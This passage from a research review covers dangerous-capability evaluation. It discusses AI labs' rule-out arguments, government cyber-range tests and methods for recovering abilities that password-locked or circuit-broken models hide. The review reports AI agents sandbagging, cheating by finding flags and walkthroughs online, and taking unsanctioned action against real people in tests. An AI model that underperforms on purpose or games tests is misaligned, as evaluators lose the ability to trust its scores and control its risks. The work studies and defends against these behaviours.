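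For the second claim, Anthropic used an index that combines many benchmark results. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best snapshot of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic interpreted as no further acceleration. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4, so there may have been no improvement, or a gain more than twice as large as the estimate. Anthropic also cited unpublished internal measures of research speed. The results of METR's outside testing were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion.

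### Borrowing a bound from a stronger model

For some releases, Anthropic relies partly on its argument for another model instead of making the whole argument again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model, and based its rule-out for AI research on the one for that stronger model. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opened its risk summary with a similar comparison to Fable 5.

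Using a stronger model's test results to rule out a dangerous ability in a weaker model saves work, but a model that is weaker overall may still be better at the dangerous task. In 2025, Sonnet 4 beat the generally stronger Opus 4 on one of Anthropic's research tests. Any doubt about the stronger model's results also applies to the conclusion about the weaker one. The method also can't be used for a new model that outperforms the earlier one. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests, so the older model's results could not set a limit for the newer one.

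Of the rule-outs below, only the autonomy claim for Claude 3 depends substantially on failure with extra help.

| What Anthropic ruled out | Extra help in the tests | Basis of the rule-out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus: level 3 autonomy | Easier versions of some tasks | Failure, partly with extra help |
| Claude 3 Opus: level 3 hacking | Substantial hints in some runs | Failure without hints; expert judgement of a hinted success |
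| Claude Sonnet 4: level 3 weapons help | Best of five attempts on virology tasks | Results under fairly realistic conditions; expert judgement |
| Claude Opus 4: level 4 weapons help | Best of 30 answers, which Anthropic set aside | Failure on most computational tasks under realistic conditions; expert judgement |
| Claude Opus 4: level 4 autonomy | None beyond tools and tuned prompts | Failure under realistic conditions; judgement of four staff |
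| Claude Opus 4.8: automated AI research | Not applicable | Comparison with a stronger model |
| Claude Mythos 5: novel weapons | Graded earlier reports, which mostly improved its results | Expert judgement |
| Claude Mythos 5: automated AI research | None in everyday use | Failures under realistic conditions; staff judgement; the trend in benchmark scores |

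## Safety institutes: the British cyber template and government tests

OpenAI and Anthropic judged for themselves when they had done enough elicitation. Government institutes now test many of the same models. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, November 2024) sets out step by step how a developer could argue that a model is unable to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. Staff at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), wrote it as a template for developers to fill in, so it does not assess any real model.

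### From the top claim to a test

The argument starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into claims narrow enough for test results to support. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence.

| Level | Claim in the worked example | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | A new kind of attack does harm before anyone can respond |
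| Risk model | It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy task | It stays below the pass mark on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them | The developer picks tasks that the model does badly |
| Evaluation | It stays below the mark in every test setup, and the testers brought out its abilities well enough | Attackers have better data or methods than the testers |

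The tests cover only familiar kinds of attack. For new kinds, the developer relies on monitoring and on being able to take the model offline quickly, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

Evaluators set the pass marks by estimating, ideally by experiment, how well non-experts and apprentices do on the challenges with only internet search. They can then test the model on the same challenges in several ways. In an uplift experiment, people work through the tasks with the model's help. In an automated test, an agent works "either independently or with some hinting or oversight by an evaluator".

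Goemans and colleagues use an automated test with human oversight as their worked example, but they don't specify what the evaluator may reveal or how to interpret a score that depended on hints. One way to interpret such a score is to consider how the pass mark was set. If it was based on the scores of apprentices who had no hints, a model that falls short even with hints has failed a conservative test. If the model beats the mark, evaluators should run the test again without hints, or give the apprentices the same hints.

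### How much elicitation is enough

The template includes a separate claim that the testers did not under-elicit the model's abilities. Goemans and colleagues split this claim into two parts, that the testers tried hard enough and that the model was not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

How hard testers must try depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough for an unskilled attacker. Sophisticated attackers require state-of-the-art elicitation, which means a thorough search for good prompts, tools such as a web browser, agent scaffolding, and fine-tuning on relevant data. Testers repeat this on a development set until they see no more "spurious failures" (METR's term) and further work yields little. Ideally, they stop only when they know of no method that would predictably bring a large improvement. An independent reviewer then reads their documentation and the transcripts.

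This sliding standard can undermine another part of the template. To save work, Goemans and colleagues let developers concentrate on the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to be dangerous in harder cases. But if testers make only a limited effort because the easiest case involves an unskilled attacker, their result doesn't show what a skilled team could get out of the same model. The shortcut works only if testers use strong elicitation on the easy tasks too. Even for unskilled attackers, testers have to include the agent software that skilled people publish, since anyone can download it.

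Goemans and colleagues identify three ways in which even state-of-the-art elicitation could fall short:

- Some actors have reasons to keep improvements secret, so testers who follow public leaderboards may miss them.
- A state may have better training data, such as a private database of software flaws.
- The demonstrations used in fine-tuning may suit the model badly, as in the earlier example of the physics problems.

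They propose accounting for secret methods and private data by setting the threshold low enough that a better-equipped attacker still would not reach a dangerous level. They leave the problem of poor demonstrations to whoever writes a complete safety case, though a low threshold would help with that too.

They don't say how low the threshold should be. Suppose that apprentices solve 40% of the challenges and the developer sets the threshold at 20%. A model that scores 18% passes, and an attacker's private methods would have to multiply its score by about 2.2 to match the apprentices. More reasoning effort has produced a larger gain than that, almost tripling GPT-5's score on *CyberGym*. To allow for the fourteenfold gain from the Naptime scaffold, the developer would have to set the threshold below 3%, and few useful models would pass.

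A government could directly reduce the problem of private data. UK AISI argues that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. For example, an institute might fine-tune a model on secret software flaws and see whether it still failed. Outsiders would then have to trust the result without being able to inspect the most important evidence for it.

### UK AISI's elicitation protocol

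*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes how UK AISI's own teams run such experiments. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Its checklist covers prompts, tools, agent scaffolding, groups of models that criticise one another, and choosing the best of several answers. Researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data separate from development data, find and fix egregious failures, and record the methods that failed as well as those that worked.

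UK AISI uses the same experiments to model different attackers. It considers how well an attacker can apply elicitation techniques, how much they know about the subject, and how much computing power they can afford. Subject knowledge helps an attacker write good prompts and judge the answers, so picking the best of several answers may be fair in a test that represents an expert but not in one that represents a novice.

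This puts the template's sliding standard into practice. The published description doesn't list hints or answer keys among the techniques, and it gives no rule for deciding when a failure is strong enough evidence that a model can't do something. UK AISI sees elicitation as a possible way to forecast what later models will do more easily.

The institute also checks whether low scores have mundane causes. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a search through 6,390 test transcripts for refusals, tool faults and characteristic mistakes.

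### A 32-step attack

UK AISI's best-known cyber test is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The agent has to steal data from a protected database, a 32-step attack that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The following month, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally able and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least this uneven would happen about 37% of the time, so these numbers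 alone are weak evidence of improvement.

A different range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but UK AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the office-computing part of the network. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer who had taken the April failure as proof that the model couldn't do it would have had to withdraw the claim within weeks. The success doesn't prove that the older version could have completed the range, so developers who claim a model can't do something need to name the exact version they tested.

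Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of such a run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most criminals could afford that, so the large budget is ordinary elicitation.

A small token budget can easily hide a model's ability. To measure trends, UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple agent program, which it acknowledges understates what they can do. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When UK AISI removed the limit, it also solved the sixth every time.

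### Being told when the attack has worked

Neither post on Mythos Preview describes the agent's tools. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the missing details for the newer version. The agent used ReAct, a simple program that alternates between reasoning and action, and the attack tools in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. It also learned whether it had completed the task, but not how close it was.

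McFadyen and colleagues call this "oracle" feedback and measured its effect on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition they received only an acknowledgement, and in the other they were told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On a software engineering benchmark, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback had no significant effect on the other three.

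The researchers had no cyber runs without feedback, so how much the feedback contributed to the range results is unknown. They consider such feedback most realistic where an outside check exists, as it usually does in a cyberattack.

Their paper also offers a way to tell whether a model ran out of budget or ran out of ideas. They compare its score at the token limit with its score at half the limit:

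growth = (score at limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

McFadyen and colleagues report the result in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens and count anything below one point as a plateau. A model that rises from 40% at 50 million tokens to 41% at 100 million is still gaining about 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so it hasn't levelled off. On UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The newer Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 much lower, at what McFadyen and colleagues call an apparent "capability floor".

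A low score that has stopped rising is better evidence of inability than a low score alone. But McFadyen and colleagues attribute weak growth to their test protocol, including its single simple agent program, and don't rule out larger gains with other methods. They describe their results as a lower bound.

Better elicitation can also make a test dangerous to run. In a later exercise, UK AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models on two ranges and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its test environment. Restricting internet access after such an incident would make an institute's tests safer, but might deprive the model of a tool that attackers have.

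### CAISI compares models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, mainly uses its published evaluations to rank models. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. It used a ReAct agent with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check for configuration errors. Each cyber task had a budget of one million weighted tokens, with each input token counted as a fraction of an output token. CAISI reported no hints, fine-tuning or elicitation specific to cybersecurity, and did not state how it handled safeguards.

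CAISI kept the agent program and budgets the same for every model so that the comparison would be fair. But showing that a model cannot do something requires the best setup for that model, and a common setup may suit some models much better than others. UK AISI acknowledged this problem when it compared open-weight models in July. It had not tailored its elicitation to each model, so it had probably underestimated them slightly. It also could not tell whether models stalled on the ranges because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan.

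CAISI disclosed more in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). It ran the capability tests on American models without their system-level safeguards, such as filters outside the model, but left the refusals trained into every model in place. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks from *ExploitBench*, so leaving them in place made no difference to it there, but doing so may have lowered scores elsewhere.

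On the full benchmark, CAISI supplied the patch for each flaw and kept the usual limit of 300 turns. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available flags, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI switched on a setting called AutoNudge but did not explain it. Judging by its name, it may send automatic reminders like those that Lee and Brumley tested. Those reminders helped some models and hurt others, so readers would need to know what AutoNudge does before treating the scores as upper limits.

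Agents sometimes find extra help on their own. In *Cybench* transcripts, CAISI identified three cases in which GPT-5 had found a flag or walkthrough online, and one involving o3. It classed these as unintended solutions. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports cheating in all of the institute's own cyber capability evaluations.

Governments haven't yet agreed on how much elicitation a test needs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes, published a best-practice document in July 2026. The document leaves the design of agent scaffolding to other guidance, including METR's protocol and a document from the US standards institute (NAAIMES, 2026).

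### Failures that nobody called inability

The two institutes' closest example of a model failing despite extra help comes from their test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was given the flaw to exploit in each of the 41 *ExploitBench* tasks but never managed to run code of its choice. The most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, so refusals don't explain the result.

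The institutes disclosed the following about their tests in 2026.

| Test | Budget per attempt | Agent program | Safeguards | Extra help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 100 million tokens | ReAct with Kali Linux tools | Not stated in either post | Network access; told when it had finished |
| UK AISI: open-weight models | 2.5 million tokens on short tasks; 100 million on ranges | No elicitation specific to the model | Rarely an obstacle; testers retried refused tasks | Network access on ranges |
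| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 million weighted tokens on cyber tasks | ReAct | Not stated | None reported |
| CAISI: GLM-5.2 | 300 messages on *ExploitBench*; 1 million weighted tokens on capture-the-flag tasks | ReAct | System-level off for US models; trained refusals left in all | Flaw and patch; AutoNudge |
| UK AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 | 100 million tokens on The Last Ones; not stated for *ExploitBench* | Not stated | System-level off for closed US models | Flaw on *ExploitBench*; network access on The Last Ones |

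None of these reports uses a model's failure with extra help as evidence that the model cannot cause harm. The institutes ranked Kimi K3 below the leading American models because of its failure, but they warned in the same report that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks. It had completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

The two results are compatible because building a browser exploit and working through a weak network require different skills. The 41 failures alone would not have revealed the danger found on the range. Even for browser exploits, if the 41 flaws were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence.

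To use that zero in an inability argument under the template, a developer would have to set the threshold in advance and try much harder to make the model succeed. For a model that anyone can download, trying harder would include removing its refusals, fine-tuning it on working exploits and trying better agent software. UK AISI and CAISI reported none of these steps for Kimi K3 and called their assessment preliminary.

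## Hidden abilities: tests that use correct answers or edit the model's internals

A model that fails a test even with extra help may still be hiding the ability being tested. To find out which methods can recover a hidden ability, researchers build models that hide one and try the methods on them. They know how well each model performs when it isn't hiding anything, so they can measure how much of the ability each method recovers. Evaluators don't have this baseline for a commercial model.

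### Models built to hide an ability

Most of this work uses password-locked models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on two answers to every problem, one from a strong model and one from a weak model. The model learned to give the strong answer if the password appeared at the beginning and end of the prompt, and the weak answer otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model could not just react to any odd sentence. According to Le and colleagues, the study found that fine-tuning reliably recovers the hidden ability.

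In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared several methods on models with hidden abilities. Le and colleagues report that prompting and fine-tuning could both recover these abilities, though only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks. Activation steering, which usually means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

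The researchers in both studies knew which models were locked, but the testers in a later UK AISI exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), did not. A red team gave a blue team five models. Without a password, one model (Cedar) underperformed on a broad range of tasks and another (Oak) on a narrow range. The other three were benign. The blue team had to flag every case in which a model scored at least ten percentage points lower without the password. The red team chose tasks that would make this difficult and did not train the models to sandbag on any data from those tasks.

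The benign models matter because fine-tuning can also improve a model that was already performing as well as it could. If a score rises after fine-tuning, the model may have been hiding the ability, or it may have learned it during fine-tuning.

### Copying a value from an honest run

Reference grafting, which Le and colleagues published in August 2026, edits a few activations while a model runs. Unlike fine-tuning, it doesn't change the model's weights or require correct answers. Le and colleagues argue that earlier attempts at steering failed because researchers used the wrong kind of edit.

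At each layer of the network, the activations for one word fragment form a vector, h, of a thousand or more numbers. The method has five steps:

1. Run the locked model on about 40 questions, with the password and without it, and record h at the end of each prompt.
2. At each layer, find the direction that leads from the average activation without the password to the average with it. Call the unit vector in this direction v.
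3. Calculate how far along v the honest activations lie on average. Call this number t*.
4. Choose up to five layers, each time adding the one where the edit brings the model's answer probabilities closest to its honest ones.
5. On new questions, make this edit at the chosen layers:

h → h − (hᵀv)v + t*v

The term hᵀv is the activation's current position along v. Subtracting (hᵀv)v removes that component, and adding t*v puts the honest value in its place. The rest of the activation stays the same.

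In a locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, activations were at about −28 along v without the password and 68 with it. If an activation is at −28 along v and 5 along a direction perpendicular to v, the edit changes the first value to 68 and leaves the second at 5.

Le and colleagues also moved the value gradually from −28 to 68. Accuracy stayed low at first, then rose steeply, and was halfway through its rise at a value of roughly 31, about 61% of the way along. The lock therefore has a threshold. Setting the value to zero moved it only 29% of the way and recovered about a quarter to a third of the lost accuracy. Adding a vector of the wrong size can fall short in the same way, which would explain why steering had looked useless.

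The researchers measured success as a share of the gap between a model's accuracy with the password and without it. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered an average of 94% to 101% of the gap on new questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. A figure above 100% means the model did better after the change than it originally did with the password. Grafting a random vector instead recovered at most 1%, and adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3%. Grafting did not lower the models' accuracy when they had the password.

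The method also recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two Mistral models that Hofstätter's team had released, but only 44% on a Gemma model. On programming tasks, it recovered 92% to 105% for three specialised coding models and 39% for a general model. It also lowered the general model's score with the password by 22 percentage points.

The locks on the eleven models were crude. Le and colleagues describe the locked accuracy as near chance, but the gaps ranged from 77 to 98 percentage points. The locked models must have scored at most 23%, and the one with the largest gap at most 2%, on four-option questions where guessing would score about 25%. A model can only score 2% if it recognises the right answers and avoids them. Guessing on 100 such questions would produce five or fewer right answers less than once in eight million tries, so a score that low already reveals the sandbagging. A careful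 sandbagger would aim for the score of a weaker model, as the password-locked models of 2024 did. The coding models had locks of that kind, so their results are probably a better guide.

In an experiment closer to the real worry, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for answering incorrectly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, and varied the wording so that no single phrase acted as a password. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in three model families. The method did much worse on models trained to sandbag while writing free-form answers. In three of four such training runs, no graft restored the ability without making the text less fluent. Nobody has yet tested grafting on a model that began sandbagging without being trained or told to.

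### A failed graft on a model that still has the ability

*The Elicitation Game* also introduced a harder test, in which researchers add circuit breaking to a password-locked model so that its internal processing is scrambled when the password is missing. Le and colleagues built a model of this kind and found that grafting made it slightly worse, recovering −11% of the gap. None of their other methods, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%.

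Several assisted methods failed, including one that used correct answers and one that used honest activations. These failures did not prove that the model was unable to do the task, though an evaluator who saw only them might have argued that it was. The researchers describe the ability as "gated, not destroyed". With the password, the model scored within four percentage points of the original ceiling. When the researchers removed the weights that circuit breaking had added, the model went back to the ordinary password lock, which they already knew how to open.

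Grafting failed because circuit breaking acts again in the layers after the edit. Le and colleagues also tried a more flexible edit that reproduced the honest activations almost exactly along v, but it recovered nothing either.

They then tested the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter's team had released, and the result depended on the scoring method. When they compared only the model's preferences among the answer letters, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and in the coherent text grafting recovered only 35% of the gap. The letter score is better evidence that the knowledge is still in the model, so a developer who claims it is gone should have to explain the 89%. The text score is better evidence of what a user could get from the model.

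Simpler methods sometimes do better. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on the Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, which come in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
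|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

In the first method, an evaluator writes a short opening phrase that commits the model to giving the correct answer, and the model continues from there. This alone brought the circuit-broken base model to 60.8%, so at least part of its ability can be recovered without the password. On the instruction-trained version, this method did no better than guessing, and the best method reached only 39.2%.

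The results for the password-locked models show that the dominance condition may not hold. Both prompting methods, which anyone who downloads a model can use, beat both kinds of fine-tuning by a wide margin. An evaluator who assumed that fine-tuning was the stronger test and reported only that score would have put the base model at 39.2%, when a user could reach 57.8% by prompting it with five examples. Fine-tuning may have done badly because the study's main experiments used only four demonstrations.

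### Finding the parts that change

The last row of the table lists a new method that works on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Niyigaba and colleagues recorded the output of every head in four models on 400 general-knowledge questions, first with a prompt that asked for correct answers and then with one that gave the model a reason to answer incorrectly. They linked heads whose outputs tended to vary together, kept the strongest 25% of links, and sorted the heads into groups.

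Sandbagging weakened the connections inside these groups. The share of possible links that were present fell by only 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, but it fell for all four models and all four ways of forming the groups. Rewording the honest prompt changed this share by at most 0.24 points.

They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. On the largest Mistral model they tested, this raised accuracy under the sandbagging prompt from about 24% to 53%, while switching off the same number of random heads gave about 22%. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points in any model. In a stronger version, they trained a few numbers for each selected head on four correct answers, which raised the Mistral model's accuracy to 71%, compared with 68% for full fine-tuning on the same four answers.

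The more useful finding for evaluators may be that fine-tuning varied widely between runs. On Qwen3-32B, full fine-tuning averaged 64% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points, while the head method averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. A single fine-tuning run on a few examples can fail by bad luck, so evaluators should repeat a failed run with different examples before relying on it.

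### Making the activations from an answer key

Grafting requires an honest run. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) used a set of correct answers instead. Their method, ActFlow, calculates the activations the model would need to answer correctly.

For each labelled question, ActFlow reads the scores that the locked model gives to the four answer letters. It leaves the three wrong answers alone and sets a target for the right one, five points above the highest wrong score. It then looks for a single vector, x, that moves the scores of all the labelled questions to their targets when it is added to their activations at one layer. The search takes 40 small steps, and each step solves

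J ẋ = γ̇

Here γ̇ is how fast the scores need to change, ẋ is how fast x changes, and J records how strongly each score responds to each component of x. With 40 questions there are 160 scores to match, while x has 3,584 components in one of the models, so many vectors would work. One version of ActFlow takes the smallest possible step. Another moves x only along the five directions to which the scores respond most strongly. In both versions, the resulting activations replace the honest ones in a graft.

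Tan and colleagues tested ActFlow on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They locked each model once with an instruction to answer incorrectly and once with a trained password lock. The figures are averages over the six locked models.

| | New questions from the same dataset | Questions from a second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning on 40 answers | 0.88 | 0.73 |
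| ActFlow with 40 answers, five directions | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Locked model | 0.05 | Not given |

The version that hit its targets exactly did worse on new questions, probably because it had fitted quirks of the 40 labelled ones. It scored 0.92 on the labelled questions and 0.61 on new ones, whereas the five-direction version scored 0.84 and 0.85. ActFlow's performance also varied across models. On a Mistral model instructed to answer incorrectly, it scored 0.69, compared with 0.88 for fine-tuning.

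ActFlow also opened two locks that grafting in real honest activations did not. On a password-locked Mistral model, accuracy was 0.02 with a graft from honest runs and 0.72 with ActFlow. On an additional Qwen lock, the honest graft reached at most 0.03 at any layer, while ActFlow reached 0.82. The honest graft had more information, because it used true honest activations from the same 40 questions and relied on the correct answers to choose the best layer.

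This doesn't contradict the inequality behind the inability argument, because an evaluator with honest activations could still have run ActFlow. But a particular method may use its information poorly, so an evaluator can't claim that a test is the strongest possible just because it used a lot of inside information.

Honest activations may still be enough to open the two locks where Tan and colleagues' single-layer graft failed. Le and colleagues edited up to five layers and closed nearly all of the gap on other locked Mistral models. Nobody has reported trying the five-layer version on those two locks.

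### What an evaluator would have to know

The researchers in these studies built the locks or had the passwords. The table shows what each method requires and whether someone testing a model that is really sandbagging could get it. Every method except the first also needs access to the model's weights or activations, which developers have but outside evaluators often lack.

| Method | What the evaluator must know or have | Available for a real sandbagger? |
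|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the reply | A suitable opening phrase | Yes, if the interface allows it |
| Adding noise to the weights | Nothing about the task | Yes, but it recovered almost nothing on the eleven locked models |
| Fine-tuning | Correct answers | Yes, if experts can do the task |
| ActFlow | Correct answers | Yes, if experts can do the task |
| Reference grafting | Honest and sandbagging runs from the same model | Usually not |
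| Switching off attention heads | Honest and sandbagging runs, or a substitute for the honest ones | Partly |
| Training selected attention heads | The same, plus a few correct answers | Partly |

Niyigaba and colleagues point out that an evaluator who knew the password would not need any of these methods. In their tests on locked models, they therefore wrote the start of the model's reply instead of using the password. This can recover some of the ability, and they treated those runs as honest. The substitute is practical, but it depends on recovering at least a little of the ability, and it recovered barely any in the circuit-broken, instruction-trained model.

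Le and colleagues found a direction using grade-school science questions that also revealed hidden knowledge of hazardous biology, recovering about 90% of the gap. In a separate test, two runs of each kind were enough to recover 97%. An evaluator might therefore collect honest runs on harmless questions and apply the resulting direction to dangerous ones.

But the model would also have to sandbag on some of the harmless questions, so that the honest runs could be compared with sandbagged ones. Those runs must also involve the same kind of sandbagging as the model being tested, since a direction taken from models instructed to fail recovered almost nothing from models with a trained lock. When Le and colleagues estimated the direction on harmless questions without using the password, they recovered only about 28%.

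Correct answers are easier to get, since most dangerous-capability tests already have an answer key and 40 answers is a small number. The difficult cases are tasks that no expert can do yet, such as designing a new kind of biological agent. A model might hide its ability to do such a task, and nobody could demonstrate the task to it.

### Do attacks on the weights bound attacks by prompt?

Evaluators often have to judge what attackers could achieve with prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Che and colleagues tested whether attacks on a model's weights and activations could stand in for such prompts. They started from one open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and applied eight unlearning methods, which try to remove particular knowledge after training, in this case knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published by another team, for a total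 of 65 models.

The researchers attacked these models in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six changed the activations or the weights, for example by fine-tuning the model or deleting its least important weights. They treated the prompt attacks as unknown and checked how well the other six predicted them.

For each model, the research team compared the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack with the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI then supplied its own prompt attack, which most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

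The secret attack therefore beat fine-tuning on five of the 65 models. That rate may not hold for other families of models, because all 65 come from one parent model and most are snapshots from the same eight training runs.

The original Llama model scored 70% on the biology test without any attack, 71% after the best attack on its weights or activations, and 75% with the best prompt. Nobody had suppressed anything in this model, so fine-tuning had nothing to restore. The gap between the last two scores is small, but it suggests that fine-tuning may give a better upper bound for models that hide or have unlearned something than for other models.

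Predicting which models are more vulnerable to prompts is a separate problem from setting an upper limit. The success of prompt attacks correlated with the success of attacks on activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text. Prompt attacks already predicted one another well, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst result from any prompt, adding attacks on weights and activations to the mix raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83, which increased the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%.

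The correlations were weaker for UK AISI's secret attack, and weaker still when the researchers used results on one biology test to predict results on another. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that resists attack on one set of questions will resist it on another. In a smaller study of nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompt attacks, but the sample was too small to establish a reliable correlation.

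### Revealing an ability or adding one

When an evaluator trains a model on correct answers, the model's score may rise because it learned something new. This is fine if the goal is to estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities, because teaching can only make the estimate more cautious. For example, it didn't matter how much OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning taught gpt-oss. Evaluators do need to distinguish new learning from existing ability if they want to conclude that a model was hiding an ability, or if they are worried about what it would do by itself.

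Counting the information in the help can show whether the model learned the answers from it or already knew them. The answer to a four-option question carries two bits of information, so 40 answers carry 80 bits. The answers to 100 new questions carry 200 bits, and they can't be worked out from the first set. If a model answers 85 of the new questions correctly after an edit based on the first 40, it must already have had most of the knowledge. In the most extreme case, Tan and colleagues took a model that had been instructed to fail and raised its score from 0.04 to 0.59 with a single labelled question.

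Che and colleagues found similar evidence using fine-tuning. They took models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous biology and trained them for one step on 64 excerpts of harmless biology. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. The excerpts contained at most about 33,000 tokens, and none came from the hazardous material, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, roughly 9,000 times as much. Training on that scale can clearly teach a model new knowledge.

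Testing on new questions can also show whether an edit has done something trivial. When Tan and colleagues fitted ActFlow's vector to one labelled question on a password-locked Qwen model, the model gave that question's answer letter on 65 of 100 new questions. The edit would have looked successful if they had tested it only on the labelled question.

Random edits rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have broken the lock. In the grafting experiments, random vectors recovered almost nothing. The attention-head experiments show why evaluators should run this control separately for each method. Switching off random heads in the Mistral model did not help, but when Niyigaba and colleagues trained random heads on correct answers, accuracy rose to 55%, compared with 71% when they trained the right heads. Much of the gain therefore came from the training, regardless of which heads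 they chose.

Even an edit that passes these checks may not restore the model's normal way of working. ActFlow's vectors were almost at right angles to the honest ones, although both produced correct answers on several models. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) examined this more directly in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They gave models ten examples of a simple task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples were wrong. They then tried to restore correct answers by steering.

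Steering worked only with very large vectors. In a Qwen model, a vector 77 times as large as the typical difference between a normal run and a shuffled one produced 54% of the effect of copying the correct run's activations into every remaining layer. In a Llama model, a vector 26 times as large as the typical difference produced 82%. A vector the size of the typical difference had very little effect, and copying the correct run's activation at one layer produced less than 2% of the effect of copying into every remaining layer. The researchers had picked tasks and settings where steering was strong, so the figures don't show how common strong steering is.

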